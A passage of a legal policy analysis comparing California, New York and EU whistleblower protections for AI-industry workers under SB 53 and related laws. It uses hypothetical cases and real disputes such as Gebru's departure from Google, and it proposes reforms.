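The company would not have to report Dana's findings, or even a user's death, under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, unless the case involved something like a loss of control. As enacted, Adam's Law requires the Attorney General to set up a way for consumers to complain by January 1, 2028, and requires operators to let outsiders report incidents to the operators themselves. These provisions are more modest than the incident reporting mechanism, overseen by the Attorney General, that a California State Senate press release lists among the law's features.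 If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of its chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, but nothing requires it to tell the state. Operators must send the Attorney General summaries of their child-safety audits, but the first audits are not due until 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

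European rules are stricter. If a powerful general-purpose model contributes, even indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, the developer may have to report it to the AI Office as a serious incident. An employee in the EU could also report a chatbot that unlawfully exploits children's vulnerabilities.

### The results compared

The table assumes that each person is an employee and has reported to a manager and then to a public agency.

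| | Ruth: biased ranking | Tom: private chats | Dana: suicidal thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main laws the company may have broken | Fair Employment and Housing Act; Title VII | California's two privacy acts; unfair competition law; FTC Act | SB 243; unfair competition law; Adam's Law from July 2027 |
| New York counterparts | Human Rights Law; New York City's audit rule | General Business Law section 349 | AI companion law; section 349 |
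| Protected by SB 53 | No | No | No |
| Protected by section 1102.5 | Yes | Yes | Probably, if she can point to a violation |
| New York colleague protected by section 740 | Yes | Yes | Yes, even without a violation |
| Protected by federal law | Probably, by Title VII | Rarely | Rarely, unless the company has federal contracts |
| EU colleague protected by EU law | Usually | Yes | Yes, if a covered EU law is broken |
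| Company must report under SB 53 or the RAISE Act | No | No | No |
| Company must report under another law | Arguably, in the EU | No clear duty | In the EU, after a death or serious harm |

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) gives none of the three a claim, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact.

The company's timing also helps them, because California presumes retaliation for 90 days after a protected report, according to *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, a guide from the employment law firm Work Lawyers. They would have three years to sue.

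### If the harm breaks no law

Suppose Ruth's tool penalizes applicants who have changed jobs often, and the penalty affects every racial group equally. The ranking may be unfair, but discrimination law does not forbid it. In Tom's case, suppose the privacy policy discloses, in a paragraph few users read, that the company trains on chats. In Dana's case, suppose her employer follows its suicide protocol exactly and makes no false claims about safety.

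In California, section 1102.5 would then protect them only if they reasonably but mistakenly believed the conduct was illegal. Their reports would not have to name a statute, but in court they would have to identify a law they could reasonably have thought the company was breaking. Work Lawyers warns that general complaints about management do not count. In New York, only Dana's colleague would keep protection, because only that report concerns health or safety. The EU's directive would generally protect none of the three, though some member states, such as France, go further.

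The line between lawful and unlawful harm is less clear than these examples suggest. California's unfair competition law bans "unfair" business practices as well as unlawful and fraudulent ones, and under one test, courts weigh the harm to consumers against the usefulness of the practice. New York has banned unfair and abusive practices since February 2026. Dana could argue that releasing a chatbot known to worsen suicidal thinking is legally unfair, and Tom could argue the same about a disclosure designed to go unread.

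The argument is respectable for Dana, whose evidence shows serious injury that teenagers cannot easily avoid. It is weaker for Tom and weakest for Ruth, because the unfair competition law mainly protects consumers and competitors, not job applicants. A company would answer that the employee merely disagreed with a policy choice, which section 1102.5 does not cover.

### If the employee is a contractor

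SB 53 protects only employees, and Work Lawyers states that section 1102.5 generally excludes independent contractors too, unless the company has misclassified them. That exception could cover many workers at an AI company. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the business proves that it does not control how the person works, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the person runs an independent business of the same kind. A company that builds AI models would find it hard to show that testing them is outside its usual business. However, some professions are exempt from this test, and a worker who relies on it may have to win a dispute over their status before a court considers the retaliation.

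If Tom or Dana were genuinely self-employed, neither would have clear statutory protection in California, even for reporting a crime. Ruth might, because the Fair Employment and Housing Act forbids retaliation against "any person" who opposes a practice it prohibits, and she could argue that this includes contractors. Section 1981 of title 42 of the US Code, a federal civil rights law dating from 1866, bans racial discrimination in contracts of every kind, and the US Supreme Court held in *CBOCS West v. Humphries* (2008) that it also bans retaliation. But section 1981 covers only intentional discrimination, so Ruth would need grounds to believe that someone had knowingly let the tool rank people by race.

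An individual contractor in New York has the same protection under section 740 as an employee, and the EU's directive also covers the self-employed.

### If the report goes to a journalist

Section 1102.5, section 740 and SB 53 all list the people who may receive a protected report, and none includes journalists. If Tom goes only to a newspaper, he has no claim under any of them, even if the company has clearly broken the law. The EU's directive would protect a colleague in Dublin who went to a newspaper after reporting to an authority that failed to act in time.

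If Tom complains to his manager first and calls a reporter later, the complaint to his manager is still protected. But the company will say that it dismissed him for leaking confidential information and would have done so even if he had never complained. That is a complete defense if the company can prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

Two other routes are narrow. The National Labor Relations Act can protect employees who act together to improve their own working conditions, including by talking to the press, but it usually doesn't cover a complaint about harm to users. Tom could also try a claim for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy, since no statute lists who must receive the report for that claim. But judges created the claim, and its limits are less certain.

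Journalists have nevertheless received some of the industry's most important disclosures. In 2018 Christopher Wylie, who had worked for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, told reporters how the firm had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles. Katyal describes him as one of the few technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking a nondisclosure agreement, and notes that his account led to a series of federal inquiries.

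### Who has no statutory protection

Taken together, the variations leave four groups without clear statutory protection when they report bias, privacy problems or danger to consumers:

- employees in California who report harm that no law forbids, and who have no reasonable ground to think that one does;
- workers in New York who report such harm, unless it is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety;
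- genuinely self-employed contractors in California, even when they report illegal conduct, apart from the uncertain claims over discrimination;
- people in either state who take their concerns only to a journalist or the public, whether or not the conduct is illegal.

There are exceptions for particular industries. For example, California protects health-care workers who report unsafe care, and a federal contractor's employees may also be protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. Neither exception depends on how badly an AI product hurts people.

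SB 53 would protect Dana if its danger rule included smaller dangers to health or safety and covered all employees. These changes would not help Ruth or Tom when the ranking or the use of data is lawful, because neither harm ordinarily threatens anyone's health or safety. Protecting them would require either a whistleblower law that covers more kinds of harm or new rules on what hiring tools and AI companies may do.

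### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In late 2020, Google told Gebru to withdraw a paper she had co-written or remove the names of Google employees from it. The paper warned of the environmental costs of large language models and the biases they absorb from their training data. Gebru set conditions for complying and said that she would otherwise discuss a date for leaving. She also emailed colleagues to criticize the company's treatment of women and minority staff. Google ended her employment at once. She says Google fired her. Google said that it had accepted her resignation, that the paper ignored relevant research, and that the email was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager.

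The email would have had stronger legal protection than the paper. The paper described risks of a technology, not a violation of law, so section 1102.5 would probably not have covered it. SB 53 would not have covered it either, had it existed. In the email, Gebru complained about treatment at work, and Title VII and California's Fair Employment and Housing Act protect employees who oppose workplace discrimination. Her strongest legal claim would therefore have rested on the email, although the dispute is better known for the paper.

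The San Francisco Public Press recounts that Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, after she protested Gebru's departure. The company said she had moved confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. The law protects employees who oppose a colleague's dismissal that they reasonably believe was discriminatory, but the files gave Google a separate reason to dismiss her, just as Tom would give his employer one by copying chats. Mitchell later told a Senate hearing that a whistleblower is alone against a rich company whose lawyers are waiting for the smallest mistake.

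### Meta in 2025

In September 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that current and former Meta employees had given Congress documents about children's safety in virtual reality. They alleged that Meta had suppressed research on the subject. One former researcher, Jason Sattizahn, said his superiors had ordered the deletion of an interview in which a German teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. Meta called the allegations a few examples stitched together to fit a false narrative. It said that privacy rules require companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in virtual reality since 2022.

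The employees also alleged that the company's lawyers had advised researchers to describe sensitive findings vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal". That advice, if given, would limit Meta's liability and could also weaken employees' whistleblower protection. An employee who follows it leaves a written record of concern about harm but not about lawbreaking, and section 1102.5 protects only concerns about lawbreaking.

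The researchers could rely on several laws. Federal law requires a parent's consent before an online service knowingly collects personal data from children under 13, so a report that Meta was ignoring such users could qualify for protection under section 1102.5. That section also protects employees who testify before a public body at a hearing, as Sattizahn and another former researcher did in the Senate. Meta is publicly traded, so the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would cover a report that it had defrauded its shareholders about these risks.

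Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at Meta's WhatsApp, sued under Sarbanes-Oxley in the same month. He alleged that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data and that Meta retaliated after he warned its executives. Meta replied that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims were distorted. The Labor Department had already rejected his complaint. Under that law, Baig had to present a privacy problem as a concern for shareholders. Tom would find even that harder, because his employer's shares are not publicly traded.

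Devin Kim's pending suit against xAI, mainly under section 1102.5, is the real case most like Ruth's, because his last report concerned racial discrimination by Grok. But Grok is a general-purpose chatbot, not a hiring tool, so it is less obvious which law a biased answer breaks. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act forbids businesses from discriminating against customers by race, but a claim generally requires proof of intent. If the case reaches trial, Kim may have to show why he could reasonably have believed that the chatbot's bias was illegal, not just wrong.

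## Arguments for and against the narrow scope

California narrowed SB 53's whistleblower clause in the last weeks before passage, mainly by covering fewer people. The limit to severe risk was already in SB 1047 and in every draft of SB 53 that protected whistleblowers. The dispute over the final amendments is therefore only partly about employees who report bias, privacy problems or danger to consumers.

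### From SB 1047 to the September amendments

SB 1047 would have protected employees who reasonably believed that their company was breaking the bill's rules, or that its model posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and reported this to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. The clause also covered contractors and subcontractors, as Broad-Cavanagh notes in *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections*. "Critical harm" meant roughly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, so a researcher who reported a biased hiring model would have had no protection under the clause. The San Francisco Public Press overstates the bill's reach when it lists SB 1047 as covering any risk of serious harm.

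One of Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024 was that it ignored whether a system "involves critical decision-making or the use of sensitive data" (quoted in Bennett, 2025, *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*). Hiring tools and private chats fit that description. SB 53 still kept SB 1047's focus on the largest models and the worst outcomes.

The experts whom Newsom then convened published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. They wrote that legislators "may consider" protecting people who report risks from conduct that breaks a company's policies but no law. They took no position on protecting contractors, although the San Francisco Public Press wrote that they had recommended protecting contractors and third parties. They noted that wider coverage would improve accountability but might require companies to set up more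 reporting channels. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, an advocacy group for insiders, criticized the experts for not taking a position in its *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*.

A state Senate panel had already approved SB 53 in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Whistleblower Measure Approved by California Senate Panel* (2025). The early drafts let employees report a "critical risk", with a threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. In July, Senator Scott Wiener renamed this "catastrophic risk" and added the duties on transparency and incident reporting. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, promised protection for "employees and contractors". The July draft also barred developers from using contracts to silence outside organizations that helped them assess catastrophic risk.

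| | SB 1047 | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees, contractors and subcontractors | Employees and contractors | Covered employees |
| Danger they may report | "Unreasonable risk of critical harm" | A catastrophic risk | A catastrophic risk that creates a specific, substantial danger to people's health or safety |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
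| State recipients | Attorney General and Labor Commissioner | Attorney General | Attorney General |

The lower number of victims made the final threshold easier to meet, but other changes made it harder. The July draft counted harm from one "incident, scheme, or course of conduct", so a series of connected attacks could have counted together, while the enacted law requires a single incident. The draft also included any cyberattack that a model assisted, but the enacted law excludes attacks under meaningful human oversight.

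The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), the analysis legislators received for the September 2 version, described protection for employees and contractors. Three days later, amendments removed contractors, limited the clause to covered employees and added wording about a specific and substantial danger. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025) for the September 5 version lists the removal of contractors among the changes, but not the limit to covered employees. Its summary of the bill still refers to any "employee" who reports a "critical risk". A legislator who read only that summary could have missed how many staff had lost protection, although the same document directed readers to a fuller committee analysis.

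It is unclear who asked for the new wording. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. His staff acknowledged discussions with TechNet, a trade group, and technical help from Anthropic. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team over leaks and bad publicity. Industry pressure therefore probably led to the change, but no published record links a particular company to the job test.

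### Whether existing law is enough

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the whistleblower clause even after the September amendments. In a joint letter that the California Legislature reproduced, they argued that state law already protected AI workers who report illegal conduct. They said that a rule tied to illegality makes clear to everyone which reports qualify, while a special rule for one industry would cause confusion.

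They were right about much of what AI employees report. In the test cases, section 1102.5 protected the researcher who reported racial bias and the engineer who reported the misuse of private chats, because both had reason to suspect a violation.

But the letter overstated existing law. It cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as protecting reports of dangers to public health or safety, but that act protects reports of fraud and securities violations. It also cited section 6310 of the Labor Code, which covers unsafe working conditions but not harm to a product's users. Neither law protects an employee who reports a dangerous product that breaks no rule. The trade groups also opposed any special clause for AI, so their letter does not explain why such a clause should cover only catastrophes.

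### Why catastrophes might need a rule of their own

Supporters of SB 53 pointed to the same gap. The Secure AI Project, which also co-sponsored the bill, and a coalition of advocacy groups told legislators that advanced AI was "currently mostly unregulated". A company could therefore create a severe danger without breaking any law. Wiener relied on the same point when he claimed to have gone beyond existing law. That was true for AI workers in California, but he was wrong to suggest that no earlier law had done the same, since New York's section 740 already covered dangers from lawful conduct.

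The supporters' argument justifies protecting reports of catastrophic risk, but does not by itself justify leaving out smaller dangers, because a chatbot that harms a few teenagers may be just as lawful as a model that poses a catastrophic risk.

Bennett's analysis gives two reasons for focusing on catastrophic risk. First, the expert group advised legislators to concentrate on risks beyond those already posed by earlier technologies such as search engines. Bennett explained that the high threshold was meant to capture "only the most dire situations". Second, bias and privacy violations have already happened, so legislators can study them and write rules. But evidence about AI-enabled weapons or loss of control is still growing, and a state that waits for proof may act too late.

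The second reason for the narrow scope is stronger. California could learn from biased hiring software before regulating it in 2025, but it could not learn from a pandemic in the same way without first suffering one. However, legislators often learn about smaller harms from insiders, as they did when Christopher Wylie described the harvesting of Facebook profiles. If the state expects to regulate such harms after studying them, it has a reason to protect the people who can supply the evidence. Covering smaller dangers also does not weaken protection against large ones, since New York's test includes both.

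### Whether safety staff make the best witnesses

According to LawAI, one argument for the job test is that employees responsible for critical safety incidents are likely to be the best judges of risk, so their reports should be better informed.

The closest evidence comes from *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026). Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. For each case, Beri and Baker used interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields about the person, the wrongdoing and what followed. Where they could not establish a fact in every case, they gave a range whose lower figure counts only the cases they could confirm.

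At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied worked for the organization they exposed, and at least 90 percent understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. About four-fifths of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives. These findings support protecting insiders, but they do not show that safety staff make better reports than their colleagues, because the study grouped people by seniority, not by whether their jobs involved safety.

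One of the 30 cases supports LawAI's argument but also shows the drawback of a high threshold. David Lochridge was director of marine operations at OceanGate, which took passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. The company fired him in 2018 after he warned that its new submersible was unsafe. In 2023, the submersible imploded and killed all five people aboard. Lochridge's job put him in a good position to judge the danger, but a law modeled on SB 53's danger rule would not have protected him because too few people were at risk.

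People outside safety roles can also see serious dangers. According to his complaint, Devin Kim warned about bioweapons months before he joined xAI's safety team. Even if safety staff usually know more, the requirement of a reasonable belief already excludes badly informed reports, and the job test also excludes well-informed reports from people in other roles.

### Trade secrets and misuse

Gandhi, whose organization, Encode, had helped sponsor the bill, defended the limit. He argued that if too many people had protection, a very high number might "take advantage of this in an unfair way". He also wanted companies to keep their trade secrets and not be "dragged in public or in private because of whistleblowers".

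The concern about secrets is weaker than it sounds because SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the press and exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests. Extending the clause to more employees would let more people send confidential material to the government, but not publish it.

Misuse is harder to rule out. Beri and Baker found that at least a third of the whistleblowers they studied held a grudge, while at least 87 percent had some moral motive. The two often went together, so a grudge is poor evidence that a report is false. However, the sample contains only people whose reports succeeded, so it cannot show how many employees make false or malicious reports, or whether wider protection would encourage such reports.

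Other programs provide limited evidence about the volume of tips to expect. Beri and Baker note that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 people. An agency can receive far more tips than it can use. But the SEC pays for successful tips and takes them from anyone, whereas SB 53 pays nothing and concerns a handful of companies.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative argues that broader coverage in Europe has not produced an overwhelming number of reports and that companies there are satisfied with their reporting channels. It cites a 2021 survey by EQS, a company that sells whistleblowing software. The survey is weak evidence because member states had until December 2021 to put the EU directive into national law, so a survey from that year could measure little of the directive's effect.

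The cost of covering contractors depends on what the law requires. Running an anonymous channel for thousands of outside workers takes staff and money, but a ban on retaliating against them does not require a channel. California could therefore protect contractors from retaliation and still let companies limit the channel to employees.

### The critics' case

Luskin objects most strongly to the threshold, which she calls unprecedented in whistleblower law. Dodd-Frank, by comparison, does not require a whistleblower to show any minimum loss. She argues that companies search such laws for qualifications they can interpret narrowly, and that SB 53 gives them many. For example, she asks whether the definition covers human error or a design flaw. She expects long, expensive lawsuits in which courts dismiss many valid claims.

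LawAI assesses SB 53 more favorably, saying that it greatly increases the number of safety problems employees can report, chiefly through the new transparency duties. It worries most that the danger rule will discourage employees from reporting, because AI risks are too new and uncertain for anyone to calculate the likely harm with confidence. It also regrets that outside evaluators have no protection, even when they help a government investigation.

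The industry groups also complained that the phrase "specific and substantial danger" was inherently subjective, especially in research, where experts disagree about what counts as a risk. The Chamber of Progress, another trade association, had called an earlier definition of catastrophic risk vague and warned that whistleblowers would interpret it subjectively. Both sides think the narrow wording is unclear, but Luskin and LawAI fear that it will keep employees silent, while companies fear that employees will report too much.

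The Signals Network, a nonprofit that represents whistleblowers in the technology industry, had supported an early draft. Margaux Ewen, who directs its protection program, told the San Francisco Public Press that the narrower definition threatened accountability in an industry with little regulation. She argued that the broadest definition best protects whistleblowers and "the people impacted by this technology".

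Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy had also supported an early draft and wanted "fairly broad and fairly standard" protections. She objected that the final law covered only certain people and only threats of catastrophic harm. Her objection about who is covered is fair, but her objection about catastrophic harm applies almost equally to the draft she supported, which required a risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage.

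### Evidence on deterrence

Beri and Baker found that organizations retaliated against 57 to 67 percent of the whistleblowers in their sample. Between 20 and 30 percent lost their jobs unjustly, and 43 to 57 percent had their careers damaged. At least 43 percent feared retaliation, although all of them eventually reported. At least 40 percent doubted that anyone would act on what they said.

These figures make it plausible that employees without legal protection stay silent, but they do not prove it, because the sample excludes people who never reported. Famous cases may also involve unusually harsh retaliation, and 43 percent of the cases concerned governments. With only 30 cases, replacing a few would noticeably change the percentages. The study does not compare employees above and below a threshold like SB 53's.

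Current AI staff seem uncertain about their rights. The AI Whistleblower Initiative reported in 2025 that preliminary results from its survey showed very little trust in the government to handle complex reports quickly and knowledgeably. One American employee did not feel well informed about the company's whistleblowing procedures and was uncomfortable asking about them. The group gave no percentages, and people with complaints may have been more willing to answer. If employees know little about the existing rules, a threshold with several parts is likely to confuse them further.

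An older survey addresses bias more directly. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to rate 27 safety measures against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons and other threats to public health, and harmful bias and discrimination. In each area, between 66 and 75 percent agreed that whistleblower protections would reduce the risk. The experts were therefore nearly as likely to see value in these protections for bias as for catastrophic threats.

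The survey asked for opinions of the measures and did not test whether they work. Only a quarter of the 303 people invited took part, and just 7.9 percent of the respondents worked in industry. Uuk and colleagues also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Respondents did not consider costs, and they rated company policies on retaliation and silencing agreements rather than a particular statute. The result still counts against the idea that whistleblowers are useful mainly for catastrophic risks.

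It is too early to judge SB 53's narrow scope by its results. The Attorney General must publish anonymized summaries of covered employees' reports, but only from 2027. Kim's lawsuit relies on laws that predate SB 53, and employees who have signed arbitration agreements may bring their claims in private. Even good official figures will include only reports from covered employees and cannot show how many others noticed a danger and kept quiet.

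### Whether other states will copy the limit

The San Francisco Public Press warned in December 2025 that SB 53 could become a template for other states. New York has since copied SB 53's main definitions but not its whistleblower clause. The main federal whistleblower bill neither sets a minimum number of victims nor limits protection to employees in certain jobs.

So far, the limit on incident reporting has spread more clearly than the limit on whistleblower protection. California's whistleblower clause would be most worrying in a state without a strong general whistleblower law, because most staff there could have no protection even when they reported illegal conduct. In California, section 1102.5 protects staff who make such reports.

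### Proposals for state law

Of the proposals, a danger test like New York's would help most. Deleting the words "resulting from a catastrophic risk" from SB 53 would leave a test very close to section 740's, and California could then extend it to every employee. California could also add the test to section 1102.5, which would answer the industry's objection to a special rule for one sector. New York's courts have rejected claims they considered speculative, which eases some of the concern about vagueness.

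As the test cases showed, this change would protect Dana's report about suicidal thinking, but not a report of lawful bias or of a lawful but intrusive use of data. The industry's argument for a clear line is strongest for these lawful practices, because people disagree widely about which lawful decisions are unfair, and a state agency may have no power to act on such a report. New duties for companies would do more than a wider whistleblower clause, because section 1102.5 protects reports that a company has violated any duty the legislature creates.

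Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to the San Francisco Public Press, so protecting them would matter. Restoring contractors to SB 53's protections would help only those who report catastrophic risks or violations of the act. Protecting a contractor who reports racial discrimination or a broken privacy promise would require a change to section 1102.5. A more modest option would be to revive the July draft's ban on contracts that silence outside organizations and apply it to reports of any illegal conduct. Contractors could then report such conduct without breaching a contract, though a company could still stop hiring them.

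Higher penalties would make existing rights more effective, but they would not help employees whose reports the law does not protect. LawAI and the AI Whistleblower Initiative both consider the $10,000 maximum for retaliation too low, and the Initiative points out that staff at frontier companies often earn well into six figures. The same maximum applies to small businesses under section 1102.5, so a penalty that rose with revenue would be fairer than a much larger fixed sum.

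Rewards based on penalties have the same limit, because conduct that breaks no law leads to no penalty. Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of the penalty that results from their report. The SEC pays 10 to 30 percent, and they suggest a higher share for AI unless the penalties themselves are large, because employees may be giving up very well-paid careers. They cite experiments in which payment made people more likely to report wrongdoing, but the evidence on whether money weakens moral motives is mixed. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so the SEC's percentages would produce at most $100,000 to $300,000 per violation, less than many of these employees earn in a year.

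Independent advice would be cheaper and could begin without changing SB 53's definitions. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, some European countries already fund advisers who tell potential whistleblowers whether the law covers their concern. Beri and Baker suggest a similar service for AI. It could help an engineer who is unsure whether a danger might reach 50 victims, or a researcher who does not know that a biased model may be illegal. If the harm is lawful and below the threshold, the adviser could only warn a California employee that the company may be free to fire them for reporting it.
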